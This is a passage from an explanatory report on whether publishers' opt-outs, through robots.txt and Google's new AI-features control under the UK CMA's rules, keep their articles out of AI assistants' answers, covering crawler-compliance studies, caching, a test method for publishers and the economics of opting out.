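The second of the four links is that opting out keeps a page out of the answer. A line in robots.txt isn't enough to establish this, because it is only a request that one named program not fetch pages from one site. The same reporting may still reach the assistant through a different program, another company's index or another website. Some of these routes deliver the newspaper's full text and others only a headline or someone else's summary, so the effect on the answer depends on the route.

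### How a refused article can still arrive

The newspaper with the egg report could disallow every AI crawler it knows of, but some crawlers don't comply. They may never request robots.txt, or may present themselves as ordinary browsers. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, documented Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for sites to charge for access. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity disputed this. Assistants can also get pages through scraping companies. TollBit (2026), which sells publishers a paywall for bots, lists these companies and notes that many don't follow robots.txt by default.

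OpenAI and Perplexity openly exempt their user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt to some degree. Google did the same for Google-Agent in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

An assistant can get a news report from a third-party search index without any of its own programs visiting the page. Almost no publishers block Bingbot, and an assistant that uses Bing's results receives at least a title and a few lines of text. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* suggests that assistants sometimes cite a page based on those lines alone. This is an educated guess that is hard to check, because such a citation leaves no entry in the newspaper's server log.

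The assistant's maker may also hold a copy from before the publisher opted out, either its own or one from Common Crawl. Very old copies probably explain few news citations, since BuzzStream found that only 15% of the cited publications in its data existed before ChatGPT.

An assistant can also cite copies of an article on other sites. Newspapers sell articles to portals such as Yahoo News, and other sites rewrite them. Each of those sites has its own robots.txt, and the newspaper's file has no effect there. A licence also lets an AI company get articles without crawling the publisher's site. The Associated Press (AP) blocks every OpenAI crawler, yet ElBermawy (2026) found in *The New Readers* that 80% of the AP's citations came from ChatGPT, because OpenAI licenses its articles. ElBermawy's company, Goodie, sells tools that track how visible a brand is in AI answers.

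Lastly, the model may have learned an article's contents in training. Its training data can't have included this morning's egg price, but it may well have covered last year's bird flu, and the model could credit that information to whichever page it was able to open.

### Compliance in server logs

A server log lists every request a site receives, with the page, the time and the name the visitor gave. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university in February and March 2025. They identified 130 bots by their declared names. On one busy site, they used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. Because the site stayed the same, they could attribute most changes in a bot's behaviour to the new rules.

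Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, so they complied least with the rules publishers use to opt out. Crawlers from search-marketing companies complied most and search-engine crawlers were among the least compliant, with AI assistants and AI data scrapers in between.

Kim and colleagues also report that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. This finding may mostly reflect the behavior of Applebot, rather than the crawlers behind ChatGPT and Perplexity. Applebot, which they class as an AI search crawler, accounts for about 118,000 of the recorded visits, and neither OAI-SearchBot nor PerplexityBot is among the 20 most active bots.

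In any log study, a scraper that uses a compliant bot's name makes that bot appear to ignore robots.txt. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the violations they saw to such impostors. They also cite an earlier, much smaller test in which seven AI bots visited. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

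The most recent figures come from TollBit, which stands to benefit if publishers worry about scraping. It counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator says about its own rules. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the share was 30%, with ChatGPT highest at 42%, according to the trade publication Digiday.

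Publishers may have caused part of that rise. A fetcher that never reads robots.txt commits more violations as more sites disallow it, even if its behaviour doesn't change. For the same reason, a newer fetcher can appear compliant. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, and PPC Land points out that a low count of bypasses may show only that few sites have a rule against the fetcher.

For the first half of 2026, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* puts TollBit's violation figure at about 15% of identified page fetchers on European sites. The earlier 30% covered requests from all AI bots, while the 15% covers only page fetchers in one region, so the two figures don't show that violations halved. On nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named ChatGPT-User, the bot still opened disallowed pages, and the figures for Bytespider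 and Youbot were similar.

TollBit's sample may also be unusual. It covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, which quotes a researcher who suspects that TollBit's mix of customers affects the results. TollBit found much heavier scraping in Europe than in North America, but Cloudflare and DataDome, which also sell bot blocking, don't see the same gap.

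These logs are strong evidence that ChatGPT-User often opens pages whose publishers have disallowed it, and OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that this can happen. The logs provide much less evidence about OAI-SearchBot, which matters more for citations.

### Pages with secret codes

A server log can't show what happens to a page after it is fetched. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tracked pages from the server to the answers. They set up two websites whose pages contained unguessable codes. They gave an AI service a page's address, asked it for one of the codes, and compared its answer with their server log. A correct code proved that the service had read the page. The address also included a tag for the service, so they could recognise its fetcher even if it identified itself as a browser.

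The tests ran between 15 September and 10 November 2026, usually at least three times per condition and with new pages each time. They covered the search APIs (the interfaces that developers build on) of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot. Most of the controlled tests exclude Google's API because it worked too erratically on the test sites.

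| API | Name its fetcher gives | Requested robots.txt | Reused a page for another customer | How long it kept a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | Yes | About 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Yes | More than three days |
| xAI | An ordinary browser | No request identified | Yes | A day or more |
| Google | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested | Fetched again each time |

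Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the file on both test sites allowed every crawler to fetch everything, leaving no restriction to obey. They saw Claude-User request the file before opening pages and never saw ChatGPT-User request it. In principle, OpenAI could consult a copy collected by another of its crawlers, but TollBit's logs make that unlikely because they show ChatGPT-User on disallowed pages.

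The evidence on xAI is weaker in one respect because its fetcher identifies itself as a browser, so nobody could link a robots.txt request to it. But a publisher would struggle to block this fetcher by any means. It sent a median of six requests per question and used 7,774 IP addresses on about 1,260 networks. In a random sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or phone providers, as a human reader's requests would.

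Of the ten apps, one requested robots.txt before opening a test page, five opened a page without requesting it, and two never opened a page. The results for the other two were unclear. One of these was Claude, whose fetcher had read the file 51 minutes earlier and keeps the rules for about an hour.

To test whether services share stored pages between users, Chen and colleagues had one user ask about a page and a second user then ask for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was right and the server had received no new request, the service must have kept the page. The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared pages between customers in every completed trial, as did the ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat apps. Grok's app did so in two of three runs. Gemini's app reused a page only for the same user, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

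When an assistant fetches a page for one reader, it can therefore keep a copy and use it to answer other readers, without making another request that the publisher could refuse. Chen and colleagues tested how soon answers reflect edits to a page, but not whether a new opt-out removes a stored copy. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the edits after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's repeated the old version for a day or more. On popular public websites, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old. A copy stored before a publisher opts out could presumably stay in use just as long.

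Publishers can ask that no copy of a page be stored by having their server send a no-store instruction with it. OpenAI and xAI ignored the instruction. Anthropic began to follow it on the test sites in mid-October 2026, but did not follow it consistently on one public site.

### Refused publishers in actual answers

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could identify articles from publishers that had refused them access (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The researchers expected a chatbot to identify the articles it was allowed to read and to decline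 the rest.

Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts it should not have been able to reach. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from *National Geographic*, which disallows Perplexity's crawlers and keeps those articles behind a paywall. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which allows OpenAI's search crawler and whose owner has a content deal with OpenAI. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, even though none of the 20 publishers blocked it.

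A correct answer in this test doesn't prove that a crawler ignored robots.txt, because the chatbot could have found the excerpt quoted elsewhere. The chatbots also failed often on sites that allowed crawling, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that an opt-out worked. The Tow Center ran each query once, couldn't see whether servers were blocking crawlers, and tested models that their makers have since replaced. The test is still good evidence that publishers who opt out can appear in answers, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens now.

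Later citation counts seem to contradict each other. Goodie recorded 31 million citations between October 2025 and July 2026. Among these, the *New York Times*, which refuses all 13 major AI user agents, received none from ChatGPT or Gemini, one from Claude, 4,303 from Perplexity and 37,642 from Grok. But BuzzStream reports that about 70% of the ChatGPT citations in its data were to news sites that block OAI-SearchBot or ChatGPT-User.

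Licences could explain some of the difference, since BuzzStream did not separate licensed publishers from the rest. The *Times* may also be a special case, because it backs its refusal with a legal notice against text mining. BuzzStream also reports that 82.4% of the sites blocking OAI-SearchBot still appear in AI citations. This is weak evidence that the block fails, because the data combine ChatGPT with three Google products, and blocking an OpenAI crawler has no effect on Google.

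Goodie's result for the *Times* is the clearest sign that an opt-out can keep a publisher's own pages out of answers from a company that honors it. The newspaper's reporting may still have appeared through copies on other sites, which Goodie would have missed because it counted citations of nytimes.com.

### When the facts survive and the citation moves

*USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but the Tow Center found ChatGPT citing a *USA Today* article republished on Yahoo News. In such cases, readers can still get the same facts. A study of cited websites would show an aggregator replacing a newspaper, which looks like a decline in source quality even though the answer may be as accurate as before.

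Such a shift doesn't always result from an opt-out. Perplexity has a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts. The free version cited an unofficial copy for another excerpt. A researcher who finds a copy cited in an answer therefore has to check whether the original was open.

The facts are less reliable when the copy is inexact or out of date. If the newspaper corrects its egg price at noon, a portal that republished the article at nine may keep showing the wrong price. A site that rewrites the report may omit that the price applies only to free-range eggs, and a search snippet may contain the headline but no price. In each case, some of the original reporting gets past the opt-out, but the answer can still be wrong.

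Judging the quality of an answer's sources by their domains can therefore mislead, because an unknown site may host a verbatim copy of the original while a respected portal hosts a garbled rewrite. The only way to tell is to open the cited page and compare its text with the original.

### Testing one site

A publisher can find out which routes are open on its own site by adapting Chen and colleagues' method and adding a real refusal. This requires access to the site's server log.

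1. **Establish what the site refuses.** Download robots.txt from the exact host that serves the articles, because a subdomain needs its own file, as the web checklist specification.website notes. Check the rules for search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers as well as for GPTBot, and look for blocks at the server. Since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has blocked programs such as ChatGPT-User by default on pages with ads, for newly added domains. A site may therefore have a block that none of its editors chose.

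2. **Publish matched pages.** Disallow one folder and leave another open. Then put at least three short pages in each, in plain HTML, with a harmless invented fact and a different random code on every page. Link to both sets in the same way, and keep them out of feeds and syndication. Because the facts are new and invented, the model can't have learned them in training and no other site will have them. Setting the rule first ensures that no crawler holds a copy from before the refusal.

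3. **Wait for the rules and the index to update.** OpenAI's search takes about a day to register a change in robots.txt, and Claude-User can take an hour. A search index may need much longer to pick up new pages, so wait until the search crawler has visited the open folder and the assistant can find those pages.

4. **Ask in two ways.** To test the index, ask a question that only the test page answers, without giving its address. To test the user-triggered fetcher, give the address of a different page and ask for its code. Using one page for both tests would spoil the result, since the fetch may leave a stored copy that the search later draws on. Repeat both in new chats, from more than one account and on several days.

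5. **Match each answer to the log.** Use the page address and the time as well as the visitor's declared name, and compare the visitor's network address with the lists that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) offers a model for a longer study. It links verified ChatGPT-User fetches on one site to earlier index crawls and to the human visits that ChatGPT sent, page by page and day by day.

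The open pages are the control. If the assistant can't produce their codes either, its failure on the refused pages means nothing.

| Code from the refused page | What the log shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In the answer | A visit from the assistant's own fetcher | The fetcher ignored the refusal, or its company exempts it |
| In the answer | Only a visit from another company's crawler | A third-party index supplied the text |
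| In the answer | Only a visit from an apparent browser | A disguised fetcher or an outside scraper |
| In the answer | An earlier visit but no new one | The service reused a stored copy |
| Missing, but the answer cites the page | No visit | The assistant had only the address, title or snippet |
| Missing, while codes from open pages appear | No visit | The opt-out worked for this assistant |
| Missing, while codes from open pages appear | A visit that the server refused | Active blocking worked, and robots.txt did not |

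Tests with invented pages can't show whether an assistant is drawing on syndicated copies or its training data, so the publisher should also test some real articles. It can ask the assistant about a detail it was first to report, note which site the assistant cites, and compare that page with the original article. Asking again with web search turned off shows whether the model can supply the detail from its training data alone.

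A citation doesn't prove that the assistant read the page, so treating it as proof can make an opt-out look less effective than it is. In Chen and colleagues' test on public websites, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer but said in 46% of them that it couldn't read the page. Testing with pages that load their text with JavaScript can make an opt-out look more effective than it is. None of the three APIs in the controlled tests could read such text, so a publisher might think robots.txt kept a page out of answers when the cause was JavaScript.

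A test page also has to work the first time an assistant fetches it. After Chen and colleagues repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting the error for as long as they checked, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service fetched the repaired page after about 25 minutes, but 70% of its answers in trials after that point still quoted the old error.

Comparing traffic before and after an opt-out can't replace comparing the matched pages, because visits from assistants change for many other reasons. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* followed an earlier study by the same researchers, which tested whether changes to the same site's content raised its visits from ChatGPT. Even with an untouched part of the site as a control, the researchers called the result suggestive but not conclusive.

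Each test result applies to one assistant at one time. Anthropic changed how it treats no-store pages between 15 and 17 October 2026, during Chen and colleagues' study, so a publisher should date its findings and repeat the test every few months.

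## Opting out of Google's AI features while staying in Google Search

Until June 2026, publishers couldn't keep their articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without weakening or losing their place in Google's ordinary results. A newspaper could refuse OpenAI and Anthropic but had little choice about supplying Google's AI answers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since required Google to let publishers opt out of its AI features separately, and Google now offers this choice worldwide. If many reputable publishers opted out, it would affect a lot of readers. AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

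### The earlier tie to ordinary results

Googlebot collects pages for ordinary listings, AI features and Gemini, so a publisher that wants to refuse only some of these uses has to rely on controls over what Google does with a page after collecting it. The CMA examined the three main controls in its consultation paper *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (January 2026).

A noindex tag removes a page from Google's ordinary results and its AI features. A nosnippet tag keeps the page's text out of the AI features and leaves its link in the ordinary results, but it also removes the description under the link that helps readers decide whether to click. Google-Extended doesn't affect the ordinary results or the AI features, because it covers Gemini and not Search.

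As evidence that nosnippet reduces traffic, the CMA cited Google's own research, which found that showing less detail about publishers' pages cut their traffic by 45%. Google published that figure in a 2019 blog post opposing parts of an EU copyright directive, so it had a reason to stress how much snippets help publishers. The research also predates AI Overviews. But even a much smaller loss would deter most newspapers from using nosnippet. Google Search and Discover (Google's mobile feed of articles) supplied 37% of online referrals to the news publishers that gave the CMA data, more than all other outside sources combined.

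### What the CMA requires

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google runs that business. When the CMA opened its consultation on 28 January 2026, Google said it was already exploring a way for sites to opt out of the AI features, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*. The CMA imposed the requirement on 3 June and explained its reasons in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

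Google must let publishers withhold pages crawled for Search from both training and grounding, in Search's AI features and in other products such as Gemini. Training includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected material. The January draft didn't cover fine-tuning for the Search features, and many respondents objected. Some warned that if they opted out of grounding, Google could fine-tune its models on the same articles instead. The CMA agreed to include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't have to remove material it added to its models before a publisher opted out.

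Google may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search results, or display those results differently, because the publisher has opted out. The CMA also added an anti-retaliation clause to prevent Google from demoting a publisher in other countries for opting out in Britain.

Google is not allowed to use some of the routes by which other assistants get articles from publishers that have opted out. For example, it cannot pay another company to crawl an opted-out site. It can still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. The CMA allowed this because anyone can use those datasets. Many publishers objected to the exception, through which Google could presumably still get an old copy of an article from a public archive.

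The CMA also requires Google to tell publishers how often its AI features show links to their sites and how often people click them, separately from the rest of Search. Google must label the visits that come from these features, so a newspaper can check in its own analytics whether those readers stay or subscribe. Google doesn't have to give separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, though many publishers asked for them. It argued that people move between the two, so separate figures would be misleading.

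Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach them. The CMA dropped its proposal that Google publish figures on how factual its AI answers are. It accepted that publishing figures from Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality, but it doesn't have to publish figures that outsiders could use to check whether opt-outs make its answers worse.

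Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in the Search features, because it told the CMA that this would take nine months.

Many publishers had wanted a stronger remedy, in which Google would run separate crawlers for Search and for AI. They could then have refused the AI crawler in robots.txt or blocked it at their servers, and checked their logs to see what each crawler collected. Google estimated that separate crawlers would cost more than £150 million a year. The CMA concluded that better controls would work about as well for much less money, since under either system it would have to monitor what Google did with the pages internally. That is a fair point, but the decision leaves publishers relying on Google and the regulator for evidence that an opt-out works. The matched-page test described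 earlier could provide some independent evidence if a publisher adapted it to AI Overviews.

### Whether opt-outs would make Google's answers worse

The CMA had to weigh the requirement's likely harms against its benefits. According to the January paper, Google identified no particular harm to users from a control over grounding and display. The CMA itself raised the risk that, as publishers left, the AI features would have fewer pages to draw on and might give poorer answers, so people would spend longer searching and trust the answers less. It calculated that even a few extra seconds of searching on the affected AI Overviews could cost British users millions of pounds a year.

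It still judged the risk to be low. Google's index is so large that it probably contains a substitute for the missing page. Google could also afford to pay important publishers for their content, and would have good reason to if its answers got worse. Dissatisfied users could try another service.

The size of Google's index helps with a question about egg prices, but not in a data void. The CMA's argument also doesn't cover how reliable the replacement pages would be. If reputable sites use Google's control far more often than misinformation sites do, as they do with robots.txt, Google will still have plenty of substitutes, but a larger share of them will be unreliable.

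Google's failure to identify any harm to users is weak evidence that there is none. Google was resisting parts of the requirement, so it had a reason to mention any harm. But telling the regulator that AI Overviews would get worse without newspapers would also have helped the newspapers argue for payment.

In its consultation response, Google warned that specific measures could harm quality. It said a control over fine-tuning could make Google worse at judging the relevance of excluded pages, because it uses some of the same models to rank results. It expected page-level opt-outs to confuse users and produce an inconsistent experience. It also feared the draft attribution rule would force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. Another respondent, the Consumer Choice Centre, thought a separate training control could reduce product quality or slow the improvement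 of models.

The CMA rewrote the attribution rule, but it kept the page-level opt-outs and added the control over fine-tuning. It conceded that withdrawals from fine-tuning could affect quality, though not significantly, again citing the size of Google's index and its ability to pay for content. It defended page-level opt-outs by noting that Google already offers similarly precise controls for other purposes. It also expects the requirement to improve the web over time, because financially healthier publishers can produce better work.

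These are all predictions. The decision doesn't cite any test that compares AI Overviews with and without the sites that might leave, and the published version omits some of what Google told the CMA on the subject. The CMA plans to track how many publishers use the controls, their traffic, their deals with Google and how well Google credits them. But it lists no measure of whether the answers are correct, so its monitoring may not show whether the predictions were right.

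### What Google's control does

Google began testing its control with some British sites on the day of the CMA's decision and released it worldwide on 31 August 2026. The control is a setting in Search Console and doesn't appear in robots.txt, so none of the surveys described earlier could detect it. A newspaper could opt out of AI Overviews and still appear open to Google in every published count of opt-outs.

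Sites are included by default. If a publisher excludes its site, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, and stops using its pages to ground answers there. The change generally takes a few days. Google tells publishers on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours". So even after a newspaper opts out, an AI Overview could still use an article that the newspaper has sold to a portal.

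| Control | Ordinary Google listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removed | Removed | None listed |
| nosnippet | Link stays, description goes | Text not used | None listed |
| Google-Extended | Unchanged | Site can still appear | Limits training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps |
| Search generative AI control | Unchanged | Links and text removed | Also covers AI features in Discover |

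The new control doesn't affect training. Google directs publishers to Google-Extended if they want to limit the training of the models that write its AI answers in Search. A newspaper that wants to keep its work out of both those answers and the training needs both settings, and Google-Extended also withdraws it from grounded answers in Gemini. Publishers had asked the CMA to make Google separate training from grounding in Google-Extended too. Google objected that publishers could then keep the traffic from AI answers while refusing to help train the models that make those answers possible. The CMA saw no evidence that this separation was necessary.

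A publisher also cannot leave AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, complained about this bundling in a Digiday report (summarised in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). The CMA had considered separate controls for each feature but decided they would add too much complexity.

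Publishers can already opt out part of a site. The setting applies to a Search Console "property", which can be a whole domain, a subdomain or a single folder. A folder inherits the setting of the site above it unless its owner changes it. A newspaper that keeps its investigations in one folder and its daily news in another could withdraw only the investigations. If it mixes them in one folder, it will have to wait for the page-level controls due in March 2027.

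The CMA's rule requires Google to offer the control to publishers in any country, but only for answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA called the requirement a world first and promised in its decision to follow developments abroad, including a European Commission investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI has broken competition rules.

### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

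For many news searches, Google shows a row of recent headlines called Top Stories. It sometimes puts this row inside an AI Overview, so a newspaper that opts out of the AI features might also lose its place in Top Stories, which is older than those features. NewzDash, which sells tools that track the visibility of news sites, tracked results for trending news that had a Top Stories row. It found the row inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American results and 17.46% of the British ones. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* notes that NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes or collection dates.

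These percentages exclude results with no Top Stories row, so the share of all news searches affected is smaller. But NewzDash found that when a Top Stories row appeared in the AI Overview, Google didn't show another elsewhere on the page. For those searches, an excluded newspaper might be unable to appear in Top Stories.

John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, thinks the control will probably remove publishers from these embedded rows. Google hasn't confirmed this or explained on its help page how the control treats an ordinary feature inside an AI one. The CMA's rule may not settle the matter either, because it stops Google from penalising an excluded site outside the AI features, and a headline inside an AI Overview is arguably part of an AI feature.

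If Shehata is right, the control would reduce the ordinary search visibility it was meant to protect, and the loss would fall mainly on news publishers, who are also the most likely to have the only reliable report on a breaking story.

### Why many publishers waited

When Google released the control, publishers couldn't tell how many readers they would lose by using it. The first performance reports, announced in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), showed how often a site's pages appeared in the AI features, but not how often people clicked. Google had until 3 December to give British publishers the click data.

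Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" for this reason. He also expected the data to arrive just before Black Friday, when a publisher that earns money from shopping recommendations would be reluctant to experiment. The Economist Group hadn't tested the control by the autumn, according to Josh Muncke, its vice president of generative AI. Carly Steven of the *Daily Mail* gave another reason for caution at a Digiday event in October, saying that publishers still need to be on the services where their users are.

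These are the views of a few executives, and there is no published count of the sites that have used the control. Google's compliance reports to the CMA, due every six months in the first year, must include figures on the use of each control. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a version without confidential material, but either might leave out the figures.

Before the consultation opened, a few publishers had told the CMA they expected to use such a control or rely on it in negotiations with Google. The CMA argued that the control would constrain Google even if few publishers used it, because any of them could opt out. But Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, who study competition law and regulation, argued in a 2026 article described by Search Engine Journal that an opt-out from AI Overviews would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice. Davies used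 to work at Google, as the article discloses.

If few publishers have opted out, opt-outs have removed little from AI Overviews and AI Mode so far, even though many of the same publishers block OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. In that case, newspapers opting out is probably not why an AI Overview cites a spam site today.

### The first click figures

Google began adding clicks to the reports for sites worldwide on 1 December 2026, a change it announced in Loew's *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026). The reports now include the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed a link to the site. They group searches by topic because Google says listing individual queries would compromise privacy.

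Google released the data with a claim that favours staying in its AI features. It said that half of the sites that appear in those features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. The other half do no better, or do worse. The figure counts a hobbyist's blog and a national newspaper equally, so you can't tell much from it about how most clicks are distributed. Google also claims that the features send billions of clicks to websites each week, but it hasn't said what share of all its clicks that is.

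An early check of ten sites was less favourable to Google. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. Ten sites are too few to test a claim about half of all sites. The two findings are also compatible, since many small sites could do better in the AI features while a few large ones do much worse and pull down the combined rate.

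A separate check of about ten sites, in Schwartz's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (2026), shows how much one site can affect such a figure. Google's AI features showed links to these sites 165 million times, and people clicked about 250,000 times, a rate of 0.15%. Individual sites' rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site accounted for 92.8% of the appearances and 68.5% of the clicks. Without it, the combined rate would be about 0.66%, more than four times as high. Schwartz's own site had a higher click rate in the AI features (0.7%) than in its main search report (0.4%), while some of the others did much worse.

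Most of the evidence from news publishers so far comes from one consultant. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (2026), Wilson-Beales found that AI features brought a noticeable minority of search clicks to the typical site he checked, and that their click rate was usually lower than the site's overall rate. The gap was much wider in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. He warns that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web. The search report may also include clicks on Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews, since Google doesn't say whether it counts them.

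Click-through rates can't show how many readers a site has lost to AI Overviews, because the reports don't record the visits people would have made if Google had shown only ordinary links. Wilson-Beales describes clicks from AI features as the traffic exposed to the decision to opt out. A publisher that opted out wouldn't lose all of those readers, because some would click on its ordinary listing instead. Some people who had been satisfied by the AI answer might also visit the site again.

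Before the click data arrived, one site used the opt-out to estimate what share of its clicks came from Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that estimate and a possible increase in clicks on the site's regular listings. If that increase was real, the site lost less than 21% of its total clicks by opting out.

The experiment is more relevant than the click reports because it shows what happens when a site actually opts out. But it covers a single site, and the result could be very different for a newspaper that depends on breaking news or one whose readers search for it by name. Search traffic also rises and falls with the news, the season and Google's own changes, any of which could be mistaken for an effect of the opt-out.

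A publisher could get a more reliable estimate by excluding one folder from the AI features, leaving a similar one in, and comparing how clicks to each change over the same weeks. Counting all clicks from Google, including those on ordinary listings, would show how much traffic the publisher loses by opting out. The publisher could also track which other sites appear in the AI answers to the same searches, to see which ones replace it.

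## What an opt-out costs a publisher and who opts out first

A publisher that opts out gives up some readers now in the hope of later gains, such as subscribers or a licence fee. Assistants lose the pages of the publishers that find this worthwhile. If opting out is most profitable for publishers with the best reporting, the pages left open will be worse on average than the web as a whole. Traffic studies estimate roughly how many readers a publisher loses by opting out, and an economic model from August 2026 predicts which publishers would leave first if each chose whatever earned it the most money.

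### What a publisher weighs

Opting out most directly reduces visits. A newspaper that keeps its articles out of an assistant's answers also loses the links that come with them, and a rival may get the clicks instead. For many publishers, each click brings in money. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated that a site funded by advertising earns about $9 to $31 per thousand page views, so each lost visit to a single page costs it about one to three cents.

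Some visitors are worth far more than others because they subscribe or come back regularly. A publisher may also lose readers without the loss appearing in any referral report. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, tries to measure what publishers lose by blocking. They suggest that people who stop seeing a newspaper's name in AI answers may also visit it directly less often.

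Opting out also saves a publisher some server costs if the crawlers it refuses stay away. Readers who can't get its reporting from an assistant may come to the site, and a few may pay. Opting out also gives the publisher something to sell, since an AI company has little reason to license pages it can collect for free. Zhao and Berman mention the server savings and the bargaining motive but didn't measure either.

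News Corp's figures suggest that bargaining for a licence can matter more to a publisher than losing some traffic. Its licence is worth roughly $250 million over five years, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), or about $50 million a year. Four of its sites, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, had about 4.7 billion visits in 2023. If blocking reduced those visits by 7% for a whole year, the sites would lose between $3 million and $10 million in advertising at the rates above. This comparison leaves out lost subscriptions, and News Corp might have got its licence without blocking anyone. Still, a company that can expect an offer of that size has reason to accept some lost traffic.

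How much traffic a publisher can risk depends on how it makes money. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that some niche and subscription-based publishers may be tempted to try Google's opt-out, while those that depend on advertising have much less room to experiment. People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026, but was large and diversified enough to absorb the loss. An executive told Digiday that some big publishers have even modelled what would happen if they left Google's index altogether.

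### Why one refusal achieves little

Publishers deciding whether to opt out face what economists call a collective-action problem. Suppose ten newspapers have reported why eggs are so expensive. If one opts out, an assistant answers from the other nine, and the user gets much the same facts. The newspaper that opted out loses its chance of a citation and doesn't win back the readers who are satisfied by the answer. If all ten opted out, the assistant would have to pay for a report, rely on the ministry's bulletin or give a poorer answer. The newspapers might all do better by opting out together, but each does better still by staying open while the others opt out, because it then gets all the citations.

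German publishers ran into this problem with Google News in 2014. After a change in copyright law, Google asked them to give up any claim to payment if they wanted to keep full excerpts in its listings. More than 200 declined but soon changed their minds. Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, compared the outlets that had stayed out with French newspapers and found no significant change in their visits overall. But outlets controlled by Axel Springer, one of the largest holdouts, lost 8% of their daily visits, according to the paper's later published version. Springer gave in after about two weeks, which Calzada and Gil attribute partly to competition from outlets that had accepted Google's terms and to the fall of some of Springer's best-known newspapers in the national rankings.

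Spain tried to solve the problem by making the fee compulsory, so no publisher could undercut the others by waiving it. Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014 instead of paying, and visits to Spanish news sites fell by between 8% and 14%. Acting together can therefore leave every publisher worse off if the platform would rather do without their content. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Google News mostly sent people to newspapers' sites, while an AI answer often makes the visit unnecessary.

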